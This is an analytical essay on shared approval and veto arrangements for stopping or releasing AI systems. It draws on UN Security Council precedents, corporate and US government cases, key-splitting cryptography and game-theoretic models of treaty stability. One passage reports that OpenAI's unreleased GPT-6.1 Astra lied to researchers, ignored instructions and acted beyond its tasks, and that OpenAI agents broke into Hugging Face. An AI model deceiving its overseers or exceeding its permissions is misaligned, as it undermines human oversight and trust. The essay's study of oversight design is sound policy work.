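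The debates do put governments' reasons on record. In November 2026 Latvia explained that its vote for the American draft on Western Sahara did not mean that it recognized Moroccan sovereignty (García, *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*, 2026). That makes it harder for Morocco to present all eleven votes for the draft as endorsements of its claim. The first day of the debate produced no new decision on the territory. After a second day, the Assembly scheduled another session for November 23 (No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, *Sáhara Occidental*, 2026).

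Publicity deters a government from using its veto only if the government cares what others think. Russia has defended the veto in these debates as a right that pushes Council members to compromise. In Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024), a Russian diplomat dismissed the 2022 resolution as self-promotion by the country that drafted it. Supporters of the rule also have modest expectations of it. At the October 2026 debate on the Iran veto, the Assembly's president said it "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, Global Issues reported.

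### Pledges of restraint

France and Mexico launched a declaration in 2015 asking the permanent members to agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. It has 107 supporters, but France is the only permanent member among them. In the same year the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group (ACT), now 27 states, launched a code of conduct for all UN members. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code has the support of 130 member states, including France and Britain.

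These pledges have hardly been tested, because neither France nor Britain has vetoed anything since they signed. China, Russia and the United States, the three permanent members that still use the veto, have not joined. They also reportedly kept a call for restraint out of a UN summit declaration in 2005.

The pledges leave room for argument about when they apply. Britain would support the ACT code only if it was limited to "credible" drafts, perhaps because a government might otherwise present a political proposal as a response to atrocities. France has considered letting the Secretary-General identify the cases, at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of fifty states from different regions. A pledge not to veto AI stop orders would need a similar trigger, such as a finding by independent inspectors. Otherwise a government could avoid its pledge by denying that there was an emergency.

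### The duty to abstain

The Charter already contains a stricter limit: a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement. According to figures that Security Council Report cites, states complied eight times between 1946 and 1951, and Britain accounted for three of those. One scholar counted 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. Later compliance was rare, but Argentina did not vote in 1960 on its complaint that Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi fugitive, had been taken from its territory to Israel.

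When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member objected that it should have abstained. The other permanent members may have feared that the same rule would later stop them from voting. Since 2022 more states have invoked the duty to abstain, and in 2024 the General Assembly called for states to follow it in a declaration, the Pact for the Future. But Russia voted against amendments on Ukraine again in February 2025, and its votes still counted as vetoes. Several states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution on the duty during the 2025–26 session, but Gaston notes that nobody put it forward for a vote.

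Security Council Report suggests that the Assembly or the International Court of Justice could define a "dispute" and a "party" to one. Sponsors could also state in each draft that it concerns peaceful settlement, so that a party could not claim the rule did not apply. These steps would help with honest disagreements, but a permanent member could still insist on voting. Someone would then have to declare its vote invalid, and the other members would have to act on that ruling. The duty to abstain would not cover binding coercive measures, so enforcing it would remove the veto only from the Council's least forceful decisions.

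Changing the Charter is no easier, because every permanent member must ratify an amendment. Democracy Without Borders' *How to circumvent the veto and establish a Second UN Charter* describes a plan to avoid this by founding a successor organization. The plan is modeled on the American constitution of 1787, which took effect after nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although the old rules required unanimity. The plan's supporters expect reluctant powers to join eventually. But a new UN without the United States, China or Russia would have fewer troops and less money than the old one, and those powers would still be free to ignore it.

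### An appeal route for AI decisions

An AI agreement could include an appeals procedure from the start so that governments don't have to improvise one. If one approver vetoed a stop order, another could take the case to a wider group of member states. This would give the blocked side a reason to stay and argue its case, and make it harder to justify bypassing the agreement. In 1999, for example, NATO's members could have sought a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly before bombing Yugoslavia. They might have lost, but the vote would have tested their claim to wide support.

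The appeal should cover vetoes of stop orders but not refusals of permission, since a wider group could otherwise approve a system that a cautious government had blocked for good reason. Starting the appeal must not require the consent of the government that cast the veto. In a council of only the United States and China, either one should be able to appeal alone. The system should stay paused until the wider group decides, because the appeal could be slow. Uniting for Peace allows 24 hours to convene, and in 1956 the first peacekeepers took two weeks to reach Egypt.

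The group would also need to control something the losing government values, which might be the signatures that keep AI chips running, the supply of new chips, or the budget and appointment of inspectors. Withholding signatures would work fastest, because cutting off new chips would leave the existing ones running. If the group could only make recommendations, a government that expected to gain from its AI system could ignore them, as the Soviet Union did over Hungary.

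Suppose fifteen states hear appeals and ten must vote to stop a system. If each state votes to stop it with the invented probabilities used earlier (0.9 in a real emergency, 0.2 in a false alarm), they would order a stop in 99.8% of real emergencies and about one in 9,000 false alarms. But if five states depended on the system's owner for their own AI services and always voted with the owner against a stop, the other ten would all have to vote for one, and the chance of stopping a dangerous system would fall to 35%. With six dependent states, it would fall to zero. The states that hear appeals therefore need access to AI services that the owner cannot cut off.

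## AI approval steps that were skipped or overruled

No group of governments has yet had to approve an AI system, so the closest evidence comes from two companies and the US government. In 2022, Microsoft tested a model on the public before a joint safety board had approved it. A year later, OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive and had to reinstate him within days. In June 2026, the US government announced a voluntary procedure for new models, and ten days later it used an older power to force two of them off the market.

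### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019, and in 2021 they set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) described the board in its reply to questions from the British government before that year's AI safety summit. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or later use in products. Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing. Microsoft also ran a separate safety review of its own products.

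This looks like multi-party authorization with two approvers, but Microsoft's description of the board includes no voting rule or power to block a release, so the board may have only advised.

In 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft quietly tested the model on Bing users in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

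A Microsoft spokesman at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time, but if OpenAI advised against it, somebody there must have known of the plan. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Either Microsoft had not told Altman, or OpenAI's management had failed to tell the board that a partner had skipped a safety review.

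In 2023, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that the joint board had reviewed. This is consistent with the India test if the board reviewed the model after the test but before the full launch. But a review that late couldn't have protected the first users.

The board had no way to hold the model back. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft ran Bing, so Microsoft already had the model, the servers and the users. Like NATO in 1999, Microsoft could act without help from the body that had not given its approval. OpenAI could have protested or threatened to withhold its next model, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

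The board would have been stronger if it had controlled something Microsoft needed. For example, the companies could have kept the model's weights encrypted until both had signed off on its release, much as Forethought's plan would divide the weights among the founders. They would also have needed to define "release" to include small trials, because otherwise a company could describe a launch to its first few thousand users as an experiment and decide for itself when the rule applies.

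### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

McCauley was also one of the directors who dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its board could remove the chief executive by majority vote. Four of the six directors supported the decision. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

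Within three days, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team and promised jobs to OpenAI's other employees. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it too, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman. On November 21 the company announced that Altman would return. McCauley, Sutskever and Helen Toner lost their board seats.

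Accounts differ on whether the OpenAI board dismissed Altman over safety. Fortune (2025) attributes the dismissal to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors had also seen memos, compiled by Sutskever and other employees, that accused Altman of deception. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. But the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

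OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman without any other party's consent, so this was not a case of multi-party authorization. It is still relevant to shared approval because the directors controlled the company but not its employees. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and already ran its models. If the employees had moved there, they could have continued much of the same work, leaving the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff. Like the Dutch government in Bosnia, the employees in effect gained a power of approval that no document gave them.

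If an international body refused to let a company train a model, the company could make the same threat, because its researchers could take jobs in a country outside the agreement. Locks on the company's chips would not stop them from taking their knowledge with them. They would need a new employer with enough chips and money, as Microsoft had in 2023. The threat would be much weaker if every country with large data centers joined the agreement.

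Other boards might not lose their power as easily. The directors never explained their decision in detail, so employees had little reason to side with them. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares. A regulator that published its evidence might keep more support. Regulators would also usually be refusing one model, which threatens fewer careers than removing a popular chief executive.

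A month later, in December 2023, OpenAI published a safety plan that gave its directors a narrower power of this kind. Under the plan, an advisory group sends its reports to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. The leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision, ETV Bharat reported. The directors could stop a release without dismissing anyone. They would still depend on staff for most of their information, and would still need those staff to stay if the decision was unpopular.

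### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave officials sixty days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to thirty days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that nothing in the section on new models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, but another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact.

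The Commerce Department used one of those powers before the framework existed. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Senior officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

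At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as the company announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

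The two sides disagree about whether there was an emergency. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company understood the concern to be a narrow way to bypass the safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass, and that the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

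Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. The return of the models doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards before the controls ended. The government may have forced the company to fix a real weakness, or may have needed a way to back out of a mistake. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, explains the end of the controls differently, arguing that the restriction was hard to sustain while customers could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

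### An old power and a new procedure

The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security, a law and policy journal, identified the most likely basis as a 2018 law that lets Commerce privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export license. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found some factual basis for the government's concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a license requirement that covered every foreigner in every country. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether giving people access to a model counts as releasing technology under the export rules.

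Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Because the department did not have to persuade other agencies, it could act within hours, far faster than the dual key at Srebrenica allowed. But the order had no fixed end date or independent reviewer. Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had stopped it, and the department gained influence over how Anthropic would release the models.

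Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The government's motives were also hard to judge. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same, but points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Several bills since introduced in Congress would create such a process.

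The export controls also made the voluntary framework harder to refuse. When the government asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company agreed. The Center for American Progress describes the controls as an implicit threat to every developer. A company that refuses to provide early access now knows that the government can halt its model after launch, when withdrawal costs more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned that a voluntary review would have gaps if major developers stayed out. The threat may have closed some of those gaps, but there was no public standard for what a model must pass.

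Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that by mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second uncertainty matters most for shared approval, because if one member of an AI agreement can cut the others off from a model, they cannot judge for themselves whether the danger is real. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the June directive made no exception for allied governments.

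An international agreement would face the same problem, because each government would keep its domestic powers unless the text limited them. The agreement could allow national stop orders but require a government that issues one to share its evidence promptly and let the other approvers' inspectors keep testing the model while the order is in force.

### The model OpenAI did not release

At least one review has kept a finished model off the market. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to press reports summarized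 in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had ignored instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI had planned an October launch and expected a major improvement in how well the model worked without human help, so the decision was probably a real sacrifice. It was a limited one, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI had reasons for caution besides its own standards. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the government had recently shown that it could force a model off the market.

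The review's decision stood partly because OpenAI controlled the model and no partner could release it. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the case doesn't show whether an outside approver could have stopped a release that OpenAI's management wanted.

| Case | Formal rule | Who could carry on or stop the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Joint review before release | Microsoft, which had the model and the users | The test went ahead |
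| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Directors may dismiss the chief executive | The staff, with jobs on offer at Microsoft | Altman returned within days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Voluntary early access, with no licensing | The Commerce Department, through export law | Both models were off for almost three weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's own safety standard | OpenAI | The model stayed unreleased |

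In all four cases, as in Kosovo, the outcome depended on who had practical control, and the formal rule alone had little effect. But this pattern may not hold more generally, because it comes from a handful of cases that became known when something dramatic happened. Routine reviews rarely make the news, whether they improve a model or approve it with little scrutiny.

The India test proves that a company can skip a review if the reviewers control nothing it needs, but it is almost no evidence of how often companies do so. Suppose one joint board reviews sixty models and another reviews two, and a partner skips one review at each. The public would see one scandal in each case, even though the rate of skipped reviews would be under 2% at the first board and 50% at the second.

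None of the four cases involved several governments that each had to consent, so they cannot show how often such a scheme would deadlock or whether its members would respect a refusal. A new approval body could start to provide that evidence by publishing every request it receives, including withdrawn ones, along with the date of its decision and the date anyone outside the developer first used the model.

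## Making a bypass costly and keeping members in

NATO in Kosovo and Microsoft in India could both act without approval because nobody could make them pay much for it. A designer who wants members to respect a refusal has to raise that price. A government that has lost a vote on a stop order will act alone if

p × H > C,

where p is its estimate of the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm from waiting if it is, and C is what breaking the rule would cost the government. If p is 0.3 and H is 100 (invented figures), waiting has an expected cost of 30. The government acts alone if breaking the rule costs 20, and waits if it costs 40.

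The higher penalty for a bypass also deters the government when the veto is wrong. If the government's estimate is accurate, seven in ten such alarms are false, and the penalty of 40 prevents seven needless interventions. In the other three cases, it prevents a justified intervention, and the harm of 100 follows.

A later review can make the penalty depend on whether the government was right about the danger. Suppose the penalty is 60, but a review cancels it if the danger turns out to be real. At 30% confidence, the government expects a penalty of 42 (0.7 × 60), which exceeds the expected harm of 30, so it waits. At 50% confidence, it expects a penalty of 30 and a harm of 50, so it acts. A fixed penalty of 60 would have stopped it in both cases. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted includes a review of this kind. A country that takes "Protective Actions" against a dangerous project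 must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Executive Council can punish it afterwards if the action was unnecessary or disproportionate.

An appeal reduces the harm a government can expect to prevent by acting alone. If a wider group of states has an even chance of stopping the system in time, acting alone reduces the expected harm by only 15, so a penalty of 20 is enough to make the government wait.

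The test has a different result when a government wants to start a blocked system. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, the government would keep most of the benefits of the new capabilities, while the risk of catastrophe would fall on everyone. It will break the rule too readily unless the penalty is severe, so penalties should be heavier for starting a system without permission than for pausing one without permission.

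### Penalties that the strongest members can veto

Designers can raise the price in several ways, and each depends on somebody different to carry it out.

| Method | Who has to act | Whom it restrains best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties | The member's own courts | Companies and scientists | A government will not prosecute work it ordered |
| Loss of chips or trade | Other members | Countries that import chips | It also costs the countries that impose it |
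| Inspection | Inspectors and the host country | Members that fear exposure | It needs a penalty behind it |
| Technical locks | Nobody, once they are in place | Anyone who needs the locked chips or model | They also hold when the veto is wrong |

In their draft, Scher and colleagues require each country to punish its own researchers for work that advances toward superintelligence. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets. Such laws would deter a company, but a government that had secretly ordered the research would not enforce them. The draft therefore protects whistleblowers and requires members to offer them and their families asylum.

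The Executive Council can demand that a government surrender AI hardware, or call for sanctions against it, but only after finding that the government broke the agreement. The council decides by consensus, so an accused superpower would have to agree to the finding against it. The draft also lists an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps to try before Protective Actions, but both superpowers have a veto there too.

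Forethought's plan has the same gap. Countries that misbehave would lose AI trade and the right to buy the best chips, but enforcement is a major decision, which the United States can block alone. It could therefore block any penalty against itself, as well as penalties against other countries such as New Zealand.

Inspection makes every penalty more credible. If a government has only an even chance of suffering a penalty of 40, the penalty counts as 20, which is too little to stop the government in the earlier example. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's order, up to 20 times a year. But the order requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Each would still have its own intelligence services and all the technical body's information.

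Letting either government order inspections of the other without a vote would be better. An unnecessary inspection does little damage, and the annual limit already prevents harassment. The usual objection to excluding the accused government from a decision, that its rival then decides alone, is much more serious for sanctions or sabotage.

### Splitting a key

Technical locks work even if nobody is willing to impose a penalty. One type requires several parties to combine their parts of a secret key. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a number among n holders so that any k of them can recover it, but any k − 1 learn nothing about it.

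Suppose the secret in a 2-of-3 scheme is 7 and the holders are Australia, Britain and Canada. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, such as 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. Each country receives one point on the line.

| Holder | x | Share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 10 |
| Britain | 2 | 13 |
| Canada | 3 | 16 |

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The line rises by 3 between Australia's and Britain's points, so they go one step back from 10 and get 7. Australia and Canada see a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and secret. Britain and Canada also get 7. But Australia alone can't work out the secret, because a line through its single point could have any height at x = 0.

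With ordinary numbers, Australia might be able to rule out some secrets, for example if it knew that the slope was a small whole number. Shamir prevents this by using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. If the prime is 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 then fits Australia's share with exactly one slope, so the share does not make any of them more likely.

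When more than two holders must agree, the scheme uses a curve instead of a line. A 6-of-9 scheme gives each of the nine holders one point on a polynomial of degree five, which any six points determine. Padlocks would be far clumsier. In a textbook puzzle that Shamir cites, letting any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet, but no fewer, takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

### Who could unlock Forethought's model

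Under the plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, any six of the nine founders could unlock the encrypted model weights. A footnote names Shamir's method as one way to split the weights.

If each founder holds one share, the United States loses the veto it has in the project's weighted votes, because any six of the other eight founders could unlock the model without it. An American government would probably object. The project could instead split the key into two parts that are both necessary, give one to the United States, and divide the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders could recover it. That would match the voting rule, but the United States could then keep the model locked by withholding its part.

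Shamir warned that if a scheme needs everyone's cooperation, each member's veto can paralyze the group, and an accident can do the same. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election whose result could be read only by combining three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee. One trustee lost his part. The association annulled the election and arranged another that would require only two of the three parts, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). heise online's *WTF* remarks that these professionals had evidently worried more about collusion between trustees than about locking themselves out. The new rule reduces the risk of a lockout, but it lets two trustees collude.

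A 6-of-9 scheme is much safer against accidents than one that needs all nine shares. If each founder had a 2% chance per year of losing its share (an invented figure), a scheme that needed all nine would have a 17% chance of failing in a given year. The 6-of-9 scheme would fail only if at least four founders lost their shares, a chance of about 1 in 50,000. The founders could also replace all the shares regularly without changing the secret, so that a spy could not combine a share stolen this year with others stolen later.

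However, the key controls only a locked copy. A model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the data center might then copy it. Shamir's example was a machine that signs company checks and destroys its temporary copy of the key after each use, but a model that serves customers all day has to stay unlocked. The company that trained the model also had the weights before anyone encrypted them. A split key is therefore most useful for a model that the founders have finished and stored, or have shut down and might want to restart. It does not stop a founder from training another model.

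The author includes the split weights only "if technically feasible" and doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches that go with them. In a footnote, the author suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy them if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. Founders would probably raise fewer false alarms, because each would lose its own hardware. But the American chips would keep running, so the other founders could slow an American takeover of the project but not stop it.

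### A model of when members stay

Penalties and locks matter only if governments would otherwise want to leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, includes a simple model of that choice, in which two rival powers have an agreement and each can cooperate or secretly defect. Once one discovers the other has defected, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most capable AI.

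Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth V. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it does not, the side that defected first wins with probability w. The agreement lasts if defecting is worth less than cooperating:

V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use V = 1.5 and d = 0.1 as an example. A government then gains by defecting only if its chance of winning, w, is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. With a 60% chance, it would get 0.81 by defecting, less than the 1 it gets by staying, so it stays. With an 80% chance, it would get 1.08, so it leaves.

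V and d are both judgments. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might put V anywhere from 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. For d, Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double it because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future and might also cause lesser catastrophes. The table shows how much the result depends on the two values.

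| Value of winning (V) | Highest w at which members stay, if d = 10% | If d = 30% | If d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Any |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Any short of certainty |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 50% |

If a government values winning four times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, it would defect even with a one-in-three chance of winning. No realistic inspection system could prevent that. The agreement would hold only if governments saw the race as more dangerous or valued winning less.

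Aarne and Petrie wrongly conclude that if d is greater than 1/V, cooperation is stable however likely the defector is to win. Their own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/V, which equals 1/V only when V is 2. If V is 4 and d is 30%, the agreement would count as safe under their 1/V threshold, but a government with a 40% chance of winning would gain by defecting. The error does not affect their main example.

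Aarne and Petrie admit several other limits of their model. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a nuclear war or be destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, the threshold in their example would fall from 74% to 68%. The model also treats every defection as total, whereas a real government might refuse one inspection or do some suspicious research without leaving. And it implies that nobody would defect if the race were dangerous enough, although a government with a huge lead could slow down and make its own project safer. They expect their basic conclusion to hold after these changes. It probably does where V is low, but nobody can measure V, and a government has strong reasons to hide how much it wants to win.

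The model also suggests that making an agreement harder to break does not always make it more stable. If an agreement relies only on inspection, both sides keep chips that they can use freely. When one side defects, the other can respond at once, so the defector's chance of winning stays near 50%. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, defecting is much harder, but a government that managed it would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on inspection would probably be more stable. Its collapse could be more sudden, though, because both sides could immediately turn all their chips to banned work.

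### A rival system outside the scheme

A member that can build a competing system outside the agreement has less to lose from sanctions and a better chance of winning if it leaves. In the flexHEG model, raising its chance of winning from 60% to 80% was enough to make it defect. Chip locks would not prevent this if the competing system ran on chips without them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a rival's research shortens the life of an agreement. A leading country and a follower six months behind both pause capability research, continue safety research, and pay to monitor each other. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need twelve months to reach the paused leader, twice its original lag. This is because 81% of its progress had come from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. The leader can use those months to discover the breach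 and restart its research.

Monitoring can deter the follower even if it often fails to catch cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody answers is worth 3.2. If the leader has a 32% chance of catching the follower in time, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as cooperating. But about two in three attempts would still succeed at that detection rate, so a government that feared even one successful breach would want much more monitoring.

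The time available to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Monitoring has to find a breach sooner and becomes more expensive, and in the example it costs more than either country gains from the agreement after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until almost month 32, close to the end of the planned three-year pause, but if it cost twice as much, cooperation could not begin.

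The follower's independence has an equally large effect. If it has the same six-month lag but makes all its progress through its own research, it can catch up in 6.0 months. In the example, monitoring is worth its price only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the two countries would never reach an agreement. If the follower also has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could then start only if monitoring became much cheaper.

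Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides some of them, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, since the original leader would still finish first after restarting. It counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets inspectors might learn, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe as China's main objection. Including the loss of secrets would shorten the agreement or prevent it.

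The mechanism is still useful to a designer because it shows that an inspection budget that is adequate in the first year may be too small in the third, even if neither country's AI has improved. The designer would need to schedule budget increases or limit new chips. Gan also finds that requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend cooperation from about 19 months to 25.5, because both would gain more from a safer pause.

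A country with its own chip industry could also leave a flexHEG agreement gradually by producing chips without the device. Other countries would have some time to react, since building up a large supply is slow. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make AI chips alone. No single country has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips today, but China has a strong reason to build one. An agreement that threatened to cut off its chips would strengthen that reason.

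### Terms for leaving

A member may also leave openly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same test but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing country must give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment by moving them to places the Executive Council approves or making them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries may still take Protective Actions against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

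These terms remove the main reason to withdraw only if the departing country complies. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. The terms are even less plausible for the two leading members. If the United States gave notice, it could use its place on the council to reject every proposed destination for its chips. Once it had left, China would be the only original council member, and no American government would hand over its chips on China's terms.

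Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Important data centers could also be located in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. That would give the host countries a veto too, since any of them could threaten to seize a data center during an unrelated dispute.

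Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. If one founder left with its share of the key, the other eight could still unlock the model, but if four left, nobody could unless the project had first issued new shares. The treaty should require the project to replace the shares whenever a founder gives notice, and specify whether fewer shares are needed to unlock the model as the number of founders falls.

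Milder exit terms might be easier to enforce. A departing country could keep the chips that run its existing models, subject to inspection, and give up only those it needs for training. It could then keep hospitals and other services running, and it would be more likely to comply because it would lose less by doing so. Inspectors would have to be able to tell whether the remaining chips were running models or training them.

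### Locks that keep great powers out

The stronger the lock, the more a government has to trust the scheme before it joins. Suppose a powerful country thinks there is a 5% chance each year that the other members will wrongly block it in an emergency, doing it 100 units of harm. If it could break the rule and suffer only 20 units of harm, it would do so, and its expected loss would be 1 unit a year. Under a lock it could not break, the expected loss would be 5 units a year. If membership is worth 3 units a year, the country will join a scheme with the weaker lock and refuse one with the stronger lock.

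Aarne and Petrie, who propose such locks, concede that many key states might reject binding rules on chips, because a rival that escaped them could gain an enormous advantage. Forethought's author, who also proposes locks, has become more hesitant about an international project in general, and now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the alignment problem. The great powers insisted on a veto in 1945 even though the Security Council could not physically stop them from doing anything.

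The country in the lead is the hardest to recruit. In the flexHEG model, a country with an 80% chance of winning gets a payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement, so it stays out. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17% instead of 10%, or if the others offered concessions that raised its payoff from cooperating above 1.08. A larger share of profits or a guaranteed supply of chips would be a better concession than an exemption from the rules, because an exemption would make it easier for the leader to defect later.

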